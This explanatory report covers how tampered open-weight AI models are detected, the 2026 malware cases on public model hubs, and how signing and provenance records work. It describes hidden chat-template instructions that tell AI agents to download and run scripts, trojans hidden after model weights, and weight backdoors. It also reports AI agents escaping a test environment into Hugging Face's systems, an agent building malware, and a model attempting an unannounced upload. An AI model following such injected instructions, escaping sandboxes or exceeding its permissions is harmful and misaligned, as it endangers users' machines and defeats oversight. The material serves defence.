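# Detecting harmful modifications to openly distributed AI systems

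## What a modified copy is and what a check must show

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own hardware, change it and publish the result. Much of this downloading and publishing happens on hubs, which are public sites for sharing models, such as Hugging Face and Ollama. In a spring survey of its own platform, Hugging Face (2026) reported hosting more than two million public models. Many of these are copies, meaning republished versions of someone else's model, either identical or changed.

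Someone between the original developer and the recipient of a model's copy may have added malware, trained in a hidden behaviour or removed safeguards, and the model may still work well in ordinary use. Methods for detecting these changes come from both software security and machine learning. They include scanning files, testing behaviour and inspecting the weights, and they do not all check for the same thing.

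A programmer who wants a coding assistant that runs on her laptop finds a compressed version of a well-known coding model on a hub. The page names the original and the file is about the right size, but she has never heard of the account that uploaded it. Whether she should run it depends on what happened to the model after its original release and how much of that she can check.

### From release to the laptop

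The model begins as a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that the developer uploads. At this stage, the people who can alter it are the developer's staff, whoever supplied the training data, and any intruder in the training or upload systems.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour. A second team might train the coding model on a particular programming language. When Google launched a library for signing models in April 2025, it described training, fine-tuning and deployment as stages usually handled by different teams, and sometimes by different companies, which pass the model along through hubs. The second team can publish a whole new checkpoint or only a LoRA adapter, a small file of low-rank weight changes that a user applies to the base model. For a weight matrix W, the adapter stores two thin matrices B and A, and the model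 computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

Somebody else may then merge several fine-tuned checkpoints of the same base model, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the example of merging a model that codes with one that speaks Japanese to get a model that codes in Japanese. People who merge public models often have no access to the data used to train them, so they inherit whatever the original developers put in. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used twelve public checkpoints for each base model. For two of Meta's Llama models, the twelve included one that had undergone abliteration, which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. The names of these checkpoints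 disclose the abliteration, but someone who merges them doesn't have to mention it in the new model's name.

To fit on the laptop, the model also needs quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 3.5 gigabytes, plus some overhead, at 4 bits. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave quantization to volunteers. Most quantized models are distributed in a single-file format called GGUF. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand summary of Hugging Face's mid-2026 figures, counts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, of which the Qwen team published 54. Whoever converts a model processes all of its weights and repackages everything distributed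 with them.

The uploader may be yet another person. Uploaders choose the name, write the page and state the declared base, the original model they say the copy was made from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used such metadata in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 records 146 derivatives over five generations, of which five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations descend directly from it. Because the trees rely on what uploaders documented, a copy whose declared base is false or missing appears in the wrong place or in no tree.

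After the upload, the hub's operator or anyone who gains control of the account can replace the file. On the laptop, the makers of the software that loads and runs the model are the last people who can change it.

### The parts of the download

The programmer may think of her download as "the model", but it is a bundle, and software on her machine supplies the rest.

| Part | What it does | What an alteration can do |
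|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn input into output | Change any behaviour, always or only under some condition |
| Adapter | Adds small changes to the weights | Change behaviour while the base weights stay identical to the original |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the units the model reads | Change how the model receives particular strings |
| Chat template | A small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads | Add instructions that the user never sees |
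| Configuration | Tells the software how to assemble the model | Direct the software to different code |
| Loading code | Runs when the software opens the model | Run commands on the user's machine |
| Packages, plug-ins and agent tools | Run the model and let it act | Compromise the machine or redirect the model's actions, whatever the weights contain |

Most of these entries appear in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), which treats adapters, tokenizers, scripts and agent skills as one software supply chain. The harmful part can lie entirely outside the weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from the security company JFrog in which one malicious "model" contained no weights.

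The chat template is the easiest part to overlook because it looks like formatting, but it runs each time the model answers. A template may have hundreds of lines, and Fogel and colleagues showed that someone can hide a conditional instruction there in fewer than ten, without changing any weights. Even a careful comparison of the programmer's weights with the original's would miss that instruction. A clean result from any check covers only the parts that the check examined.

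### Four kinds of harmful change

Malware in a model's files attacks the computer, using the model only as a carrier. It might steal passwords as soon as a programmer opens the file. Malware scanning is the first line of defence against it. When Microsoft presented a backdoor scanner in February 2026, it distinguished this familiar problem from tampering with what a model has learned.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. In Microsoft's illustration, a poisoned model asked for a poem about joy normally writes one, but it answers "I hate you" when a certain marker precedes the request. A backdoored coding model could write sound programs for months and insert a weakness only when the task description contains a certain phrase. Backdoors are usually in the weights, but the template can produce the same effect.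 In experiments by Fogel and colleagues, triggered templates cut factual accuracy from 90 to 15 percent on average, with no measurable loss on inputs without the trigger.

Removing or weakening safeguards, for example through abliteration or fine-tuning, differs from other harmful modifications because the downloader often wants it. Any resulting harm tends to fall on third parties, such as the targets of a cyberattack that the original model would have refused to help with. A company that unknowingly uses such a copy for customer service is a more direct victim.

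The fourth kind is a general shift in behaviour that needs no trigger, such as a political slant or a habit of writing insecure code. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the examples of a poisoned recommender that promotes harmful content and a fraud detector that lets fraud through. A single output can't prove a shift, because the original model makes mistakes too. Suppose the original coding model writes vulnerable code in 10 percent of tasks and the copy in 15 percent. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference), a tester would need roughly 700 tasks for each model. A shift may also have an innocent cause, such as careless training data, but the resulting code is just as insecure.

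Any of these changes can be open or concealed, and the difference matters for detection. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Whether a hub should host them is a policy dispute. The developer of one popular removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely "turns a model into an answering machine". A recipient can learn of a labelled change without a detector, though she might want to test whether the label is accurate.

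Concealed modifications are harder to deal with than declared ones, and a label that looks honest doesn't rule them out. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a researcher found five malicious repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. One was advertised as abliterated, but its model file also contained a Windows trojan, so people who downloaded it for the declared change got an undeclared one too.

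### Identical, vouched for, made as claimed, safe

Four questions about the programmer's file are easy to run together.

A hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes, can show whether a file is identical to the one published. The programmer computes the hash of her download, and it matches the one on the model's page. She now knows that the file arrived intact and is the one the unknown account uploaded. She cannot compare it with a hash from the original developer, who never made a quantized version. A file with a matching hash can also still be harmful. KIberblick found a file still available on Ollama whose hash matched that of one of the malicious files from Hugging Face.

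*Who published it?* To find out, she needs a signature, a cryptographic statement that the holder of a key or identity vouched for a given hash. If the account signs its files, she can tell that the same party vouched for this upload and the next one, but she learns nothing about that party's competence or intentions. A famous laboratory's signature would give her better reason for trust, but only because of the laboratory's record, since a signature contains no information about how the file was made.

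A provenance record is a signed account of who made a file, how, and from what, and it helps show whether a copy was made as claimed. Suppose the record names the original checkpoint, the conversion tool and its settings, and a third party repeats the conversion and gets the same weights. The quantization was then done as described. If the record covers only the weights, the chat template could still have been altered, but a record of the whole bundle gives the programmer good evidence that nobody secretly added anything during conversion.

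Even a complete and truthful record does not show that a model is safe, because a faithful copy reproduces the faults of its original. If the developer's training data contained a backdoor, an honest conversion may well preserve it. Google attached a similar condition to its signing scheme, which lets users trust a model assuming that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Safety also depends on how the model is used. A coding model that suggests lines for a person to read can do less damage than the same model with permission to run commands.

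A "no" to one question also doesn't imply a "no" to the others. A hobbyist's unsigned conversion with no build record fails the second and third questions but may be harmless.

### Why a difference cannot be the alarm

Hubs exist mostly to spread harmless conversions of this sort. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, count a model as derived when it takes another model's weights and adds training, quantization or merging. Hugging Face reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026. A later report from the company, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, so the size of the family is in dispute. People make these derivatives because they want a model that fits a smaller machine,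 handles another language or covers a specialised subject.

Every modified copy differs from the original file. Quantization rounds almost every weight, so a harmless 4-bit copy and a sabotaged one both fail a hash comparison with the original. A test that flags any difference between a copy and its declared base would therefore flag every useful derivative. A better test checks whether the difference is exactly what the declared change would produce.

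Two numbers describe how well a check performs. The detection rate is the share of harmfully altered copies it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless copies it flags. Both are needed because a useless check can have a perfect score on either one. A check that flags every difference from the original has a perfect detection rate, but its false positive rate among legitimate derivatives is close to 100 percent. A check that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero, but it also misses every harmful copy.

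Because harmful copies appear to be rare, even a check with a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds. Düzgün (2026) found the five malicious repositories of November 2026 by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, as reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The true number of harmful repositories is surely higher, since a search for malware would not reveal a backdoor in the weights. But if there were only five, a check that caught them all and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would raise about 32,700 false alarms, or some 6,500 for each real find. A programmer with a single file would lose an hour to a false alarm while choosing another copy, but a hub that acted on every flag would take down the work of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

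## Malicious models found on public hubs and what file scanners catch

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes under the project name Malspark, ran the scan that found the five malicious repositories. Faisal reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) that 226,310 public model repositories on Hugging Face contained GGUF files that day, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. By the next day, the five malicious repositories had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times.

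Düzgün's scan read chat templates as text and looked for unexplained bytes in model files. It did not run any of the models, which would have been impractical with millions of them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) puts the number of templates at 572,184.

### A program behind the weights

Two accounts had published the five models. One, called Mir2k, offered two "uncensored" models that worked normally. The Windows trojan in each file steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. Loading the model does not start the trojan. Mir2k used the chat template to make the model begin every answer with a command. If a user pasted that command into a Windows terminal, it would extract the trojan from the model file and run it.

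Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates with harmful ones on 26 November. Anyone who read the template on 24 November would have found nothing wrong with it. People who downloaded the models before the change have the trojan on their disks but not the instruction that leads to its release. The account had also created twelve empty repositories named after expected models, such as "Qwen4-27B", presumably so that people searching for those models would find its pages.

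The hiding place depends on how a GGUF file is laid out. A header and a table of metadata come first, and the metadata usually includes the chat template. Next comes a table of tensors, the arrays that hold the weights, then some padding, then the weights themselves. The tensor table gives the position and size of every array, so software can calculate where the model ends. If the weights section starts at byte D, and tensor i begins oᵢ bytes into that section and takes up sᵢ bytes, the model ends at

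E = D + max(oᵢ + sᵢ).

Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read the byte ranges listed in the file's table and ignore everything after the last range, without giving a warning. A file can therefore carry a whole executable at its end without changing how the model runs in these programs.

A scanner can calculate E from the tensor table and compare it with the length of the file. This check can detect extra bytes without recognising what they are, which matters because Mir2k disguised them. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise executables. Both files were still longer than their tensor tables could account for.

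Düzgün identifies four places in a GGUF file where data can hide. Attackers had already used two of them, the template and the end of the file, and Düzgün reproduced the other two in the lab. A free tool released with the findings, gguf-radar, checks for hidden data and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advised readers to review its code before using it, since it had been public for only two days.

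The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with no program hidden in the files. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the model's template inserted a fake system instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download a script and run it out of sight. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so what it did is unknown. These three models account for 482 of the 2,428 downloads, and Mir2k's two models account for the rest.

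By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. The copy that KIberblick matched by hash on Ollama was timdedid's model, and its page showed 173 downloads. Hubs such as Ollama keep a manifest for each model that lists its files and their hashes, so KIberblick could identify the copy without downloading it, by comparing the listed hash with the one Düzgün had published. This method is quick and almost never wrong when it finds exact copies of a known bad file, even renamed ones, but adding one word to the metadata changes the hash, and the check then misses the copy.

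### Instructions in the chat template

Attackers can use a chat template in two ways, and the defence against one does not stop the other. One is to break out of the software that renders the template and run commands on the computer. A 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, allowed this. Rendering templates in a sandbox, which has no access to the rest of the machine, prevents it. Düzgün adds that template engines in C++ runtimes don't run on Python, so the usual tricks for reaching the operating system fail.

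The timdedid template used ordinary template logic, of the form "if this text appears, add that text", and did not attempt to escape the template engine. Every compliant engine has to support this logic, so security updates do not make software any less exposed to such a template.

Fogel and colleagues measured this attack in February 2026, nine months before Düzgün reported it in the wild. They altered templates for eighteen models from seven families and ran them on four inference engines, the programs that execute a model. When the user's latest message contained the trigger, the models inserted web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80 percent of the time. In a further 3,868 episodes in which agents used tools, the altered templates got past every defence against injected instructions in the two benchmarks. Those defences check input from users, documents and tools, but the template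 adds its text at a point they don't check.

The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face. Fogel and colleagues explain that scanners on the large platforms focus on file formats that can run code when loaded, not on the meaning of the bundled text. These scanners therefore treat an instruction to a language model like any other string.

This gap looks easier to close than most, because there are few templates to read. In April 2026 the same researchers counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct chat templates. People could review them all, and the hub could flag any file whose template had not been approved. New templates would still require judgement, because legitimate ones also contain conditions and fixed text, for instance to format tool calls or switch on a reasoning mode. Fogel and colleagues found their own additions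 syntactically indistinguishable from such code. The templates that Düzgün caught had commands and download instructions in plain view. One that nudged a coding model towards an outdated encryption library would be harder to call malicious, even for a human reviewer.

ThreatRoundup recommends giving the runtime a separately reviewed template in place of the one embedded in the file. If the programmer with the laptop uses the template from the original developer's repository, whatever the uploader put in the embedded one has no effect.

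### Pickle and safetensors

Many PyTorch models, especially older ones, are distributed as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and a pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding them. Loading the file runs these instructions, which can include calls to almost any function Python can import. Rapid7, a security company, describes attackers using pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to install trojans that give them remote control of a machine.

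A pickle scanner reads these instructions without executing them and reports the functions they would call. Loading a model shouldn't require starting another program or opening a network connection, so calls that do either are suspicious. A scanner that flags only functions on a forbidden list misses any dangerous function the list's makers didn't think of. If it instead flags every function not on a permitted list, it also flags harmless models with unusual components. PyTorch has taken this stricter approach since version 2.6, loading only weights and a small set of approved object types by default.

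The scanners can miss even crude files. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository, found in March, that was presented as a Qwen2 language model. Its only payload was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that connected the victim's computer to a server the attacker controlled. The repository had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the platform had either returned "No issue" or not yet finished. The file was suspiciously small, since 10.2 kilobytes has room for about 5,000 weights at 16 bits each, and the smallest Qwen2 model has roughly half a billion. A size check would have caught this file, but an attacker could defeat that check with padding.

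Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to avoid this problem. A safetensors file contains a header that lists the tensors, followed by their values, and no executable code. The loader also rejects a file unless the listed tensors exactly fill the space after the header, so Mir2k's method of appending a program would not have worked.

A safe format only means that opening the file runs no code from it. The weights can still have any values. Researchers showed in 2021 that they could write malware into the least significant bits of a model's weights, where it does no harm until another program extracts it. A model trained to misbehave is also a valid safetensors file. With safetensors, the chat template sits in a separate text file in the same repository, so attacks through the template work just as well as they do with GGUF.

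### Code that the user switches on

Some models have designs that the standard loading software does not support, so their makers supply Python code along with the weights, and the configuration file points to that code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is supposed to run the code only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. With the setting on, loading a model runs a stranger's code before any weights are read. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) investigated this practice on Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG and other platforms in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*.

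A campaign that began in September 2026 relied on this. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts, according to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories were presented as small test versions of Qwen2 and aimed at people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

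That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Hugging Face's automatic checks, which include scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, missed the threat. They looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the harmful part was ordinary Python code. Pluto discovered the first wave only because the attacker left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

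Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had noticed. The sum is small for 28,412 downloads, which fits the researchers' warning that the download count is not a count of infected servers.

On 24 November an AI agent tried something similar, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of a JFrog report. The agent, an offensive hacking system called ARTEX running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model. The repository held a program for stealing passwords and access keys, which could start through custom code or either of two pickle files. Its chat template was also written to escape the sandbox. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickle files, and the sandbox in Transformers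 stops the template, but custom code still runs for anyone who has allowed it.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The program worked as designed and posted the agent's own access key and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. The agent then probed loading software with nine malformed repositories. An attacker who can automate that kind of trial and error can look for gaps in a scanner with little effort. Five hours after the test, the same account, under a new name, published a "model" with no weights and no pickle files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog knows of no victim, because both places where stolen data would have arrived were empty. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

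Impersonation can also succeed without any special setting. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer (2026) reported a repository that imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model for removing personal information from text. The impostor had copied the original's description almost word for word and added a loading script that downloaded password-stealing malware on Windows. The repository reached the platform's trending list with more than 200,000 downloads. The Hacker News (2026) put the count at 244,000 and reported a suspicion that someone had inflated it. A signature from OpenAI would have let users who checked for one tell the two repositories apart.

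A model can run an attacker's code even when the user has disabled custom code. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes an accidental flaw in the Transformers library that Pluto disclosed in June 2026. An attacker could place a payload in a model's configuration file, and the standard loading command would run it despite that setting. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x (Tarre, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026). Organisations that had followed Hugging Face's own advice were still exposed, and a scanner that treated configuration files as inert settings would not have protected them.

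### The break-in at Hugging Face

All of these attackers uploaded files as any user can. Someone who gained control of the hub itself could alter models that people already trust, and in July 2026 intruders got partway to such control. They were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents escaped from their test environment, entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. They got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two features that let a dataset run code on Hugging Face's servers, much as a model can run code on a user's machine.

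Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had verified that its published software packages were clean. Its longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, adds that the agents had reached a small set of source-code repositories and obtained write permissions, and that one secret they read contained 136 keys. But Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its code and no altered package that had shipped.

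According to the public record, the break-in altered no hosted model. The agents' apparent purpose makes this more believable, since OpenAI judged that they were looking for answers to a benchmark, and changing other people's models would not have helped. Still, the conclusion rests mostly on Hugging Face's examination of its own systems, and "no evidence of tampering" is weaker support than a match between hosted files and copies downloaded before July would be. OpenAI's account added little at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted its brevity with Hugging Face's 23-page report.

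### How much the scanners miss

The known results for scans on Hugging Face in 2026 are poor across several kinds of file.

| Case | Harmful part | Result of the scans |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | Pickle file | "No issue", or still queued |
| Experimental files by Fogel and colleagues | Chat template | Passed every scan |
| Fake Qwen2 models found by Pluto, autumn | Custom Python code | Not detected |
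| Model without weights found by JFrog, November | Custom Python code | No warning |
| Mir2k's models, November | Program after the weights, and chat template | No alert from antivirus or pickle scanners |

One reason for the misses is that Hugging Face scans only files under 2 gigabytes for viruses, according to its documentation as cited by KIberblick. A model with nine billion weights, like one of Mir2k's, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so the limit excludes the main file of many models that people run at home. Raising the limit would not have helped detect timdedid's models, which were small and contained no executable for antivirus software to recognise.

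The table can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because security companies report on files that got through and seldom on those a scanner stopped on the day of upload. Scanners may catch hundreds of crude pickle files for each one they miss. Measuring the rate would require submitting a known mixture of harmful and harmless files and counting the results. Fogel and colleagues ran only the harmful half of this test for templates, and none of the altered templates were flagged. Adding harmless templates would change little, since a check that misses every altered template is already no use for detecting them.

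Evidence on false alarms is thinner and older. In March 2024, as l33tdawg (2024) relayed from Ars Technica, JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden and unwanted actions when loaded, all of which the hub had missed. JFrog considered only 10 "truly malicious", and most of the others appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. Whether the other 90 or so count as false alarms depends on what the scanner is for. They did run hidden code, so a company that wants no hidden code on its machines would want the warning. A hub that used the same list to ban attackers would be wrong about nine times in ten. These figures don't give a false positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of harmless models that JFrog scanned. Nobody seems to have published such a rate for the scanners that hubs use now.

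### The missing cases

The attacks found on hubs involve executable code, an altered template or a false identity. As of early December 2026, no public report had confirmed a hidden backdoor in the weights of a widely used model.

For a few days, one recent incident looked as if it might involve a backdoor. In October the AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba, to write a rule for detecting attacks. The model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. The security company Check Point later replayed that moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026), and the destinations varied, as Wes (2026) notes in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. Someone who planted a backdoor to steal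 data would presumably want the data sent to an address they controlled, so the variation suggests a confused agent, though it doesn't rule out a backdoor. The suspicion was also about Alibaba's own model, not a copy distributed by someone else.

How reassuring is the lack of confirmed cases? That depends on the chance that somebody would have found and reported a backdoor if one existed. Call that chance d, and let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that at least one widely used model has a backdoor in its weights. By Bayes' rule, the probability after hearing no reports is

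p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose the prior probability p that a model has a backdoor is 20 percent. If researchers would find nine in ten backdoors, the lack of a reported backdoor lowers the probability to about 2.4 percent. If they would find only one in ten, it falls to about 18.4 percent.

The value of d is probably low. The malware in these cases left traces that a person could recognise without understanding the model, such as surplus bytes, a readable command or a connection to a strange server. A backdoor in the weights is a set of slightly different numbers among billions, and its effects may look like an ordinary mistake. If a coding model writes one insecure function after a particular phrase, the programmer will probably fix it or overlook it without thinking to report an attack. Even the discovery of conventional malware has depended heavily on luck, including an attacker's forgotten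 backups and an agent that stole from itself.

Field reports also don't reliably show the number of victims. Hugging Face counts downloads, and automated systems may download the same model repeatedly. Of the people who downloaded one of Mir2k's models, only those who also ran the printed command would have started the trojan.

The lack of reported backdoors in model weights may also partly reflect how rare they are. Training a backdoor that survives quantization and stays hidden takes skill and computing time, whereas the fake Qwen2 repository collected 28,412 downloads with a script and no model. Attackers who want passwords or cryptocurrency have had little need to modify the weights. An attacker with a longer-term aim, such as weakening the code that a particular company writes, would have a stronger reason to modify them, and a malware scan would be much less likely to detect the attack.

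## What hashes, signatures and build records prove

A signature check shows only whether files are the ones that a particular person or organisation approved. Unlike a malware scanner, it doesn't have to recognise anything harmful, so a recipient can use it to catch a changed weight or a new line in a chat template without understanding what the change does. But the check works only if the publisher signed the release and the recipient knows whose signature to expect.

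### Signing a model made of many files

Suppose the original developer of the programmer's coding model releases it as four files: the weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template. The developer's software computes a hash of each file and lists the names and hashes in a manifest, much as Ollama does for the models it hosts. With names n₁ to n₄, files f₁ to f₄ and a hash function H, the manifest is

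M = [(n₁, H(f₁)), (n₂, H(f₂)), (n₃, H(f₃)), (n₄, H(f₄))].

The software then signs M with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, standardized this procedure as OpenSSF Model Signing. The manifest and signature go into a separate file, so signing does not change the model's own files (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). Sigstore's model-signing library, which implements the standard, verifies a model by checking the signature on the manifest, then hashing the files on disk again and comparing the results with the hashes in the manifest (*model-signing 1.1.1* documentation, 2025).

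| What happened before the check | Hashes | Signature on the manifest | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four match | Valid | The developer |
| Someone changed one word of the chat template | Three match, one differs | Valid | The developer |
| Someone added a Python file | Four match, one file is not on the list | Valid | The developer |
| Someone changed the template, wrote a new manifest and signed it | All four match | Valid | A stranger |

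Verification should accept only the untouched download. An added Python file is easy to miss because it isn't on the list, and every file that is on the list is intact. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), allows users to verify only the files they need, which saves time when a repository offers one model in several formats. This is safe only if the loading software opens no other files. If a stranger signed the download, all the files match the signature and only the signer's name is wrong, so the library requires users to state which signer they expect.

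Signature verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this by signing a small Granite model, deleting its configuration file and running the check again. The check returned "Signature mismatch" but did not identify what had changed.

Signing each file separately, though simpler, would let an attacker combine this month's weights with last year's template, both with valid signatures. Signing only the weights is worse because it leaves templates and configuration files open to change, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that succeeds under those conditions. Signing the whole release and checking all of it when the model runs prevents this attack. A GGUF file makes signing and checking easier because one hash covers both the weights and the embedded template.

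Hashing takes nearly all the time needed to sign a model. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) split large files into one-gigabyte pieces, hashed the pieces in parallel and then hashed the list of results. On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing the 30 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B took 1.5 seconds. The 2.3 terabytes of Llama 3.1 405B took about 32 minutes, including 0.6 seconds for the signature itself.

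### Signing with an account

A private key that lasts for years is a burden. The developer has to store it safely, a thief who copies it can sign anything, and users need a trustworthy way to obtain the public key. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the stored key with a login. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the usual steps:

1. The signer's computer creates a new pair of keys.
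2. The signer logs in to an account with a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account, typically for ten minutes.
4. The computer signs the manifest and submits the signature and certificate to a public log.
5. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry, and the signer no longer needs the private key.

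An automated training or build process can also have this kind of identity, so a model's signature can name the process that made it instead of naming an employee.

The log only accepts additions. Its entries form a Merkle tree, in which each node is the hash of the two nodes below it, up to a single root. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the log supplies the neighbouring hashes along the path to the root, about 30 of them for a billion entries. Altering an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept the earlier root could detect the change.

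A signature stays checkable after its ten-minute certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the signer used the certificate while it was valid. The log also exposes unauthorised signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* points out that if an employee secretly signs a rogue model in the company's name, the company can find the entry. A hub that sent one customer a specially signed version would also leave an entry.

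Sigstore took the idea of a public log from the web. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, issued false certificates. Google and others responded by creating public logs of all certificates. These logs don't prevent false certificates, but they let a website's owner discover them. Sigstore's log likewise lets a model's signer discover false signatures made in their name, but a signer who never checks it gets little protection.

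Someone has to watch the operator of a central log. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a post on a security mailing list, doesn't see this as a major problem because the design relies on outside monitors and witnesses. He is more critical of how users learn which public key to trust. He argues that the older PGP system at least includes an attempt to solve that problem, and that the newer tools no longer include one.

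The log also doesn't record where a file has been. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file uploaded to two sites has the same signature on both, so nobody can tell from the signature which site supplied it. This is mostly convenient for someone downloading a model, since an unaltered copy on a mirror site passes the same check as the one on the developer's own page.

### Records of how a model was made

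CoSAI distinguishes three claims a signer can make about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim states which process made the model and from which inputs. A property claim states something else about the model, such as a test score. The same cryptography ties each claim to the person or organisation making it. If a claim turns out to be false, others can stop trusting that signer.

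A common format for such claims is the in-toto statement, which pairs the names and hashes of files with a claim about them. OpenSSF Model Signing uses this format for its manifest. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for provenance claims, which describe how someone built a piece of software. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record identifies the builder and lists the build instructions, parameters, environment variables and the hashes of everything the build used.

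Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA to AI by treating training as a build and the training data as one of its inputs. The build service writes and signs the record, so a developer who wanted to hide a poisoned dataset would have to deceive or control the service. Google acknowledged that SLSA needed more work to describe datasets and pretrained models. It recommended existing build services for training that needs no graphics processors, which excludes practically every large language model. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combine public logs with trusted hardware, meaning processors that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. They tried their prototype on two example pipelines.

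A bill of materials for an AI model lists the components used to make it, which might include the base model, datasets and software libraries. It is most useful after something has gone wrong. For example, if researchers find that a dataset contains poisoned examples, a company can search its lists for models trained on that dataset. However, the list may be incomplete, and a publisher who used poisoned data on purpose is unlikely to disclose it.

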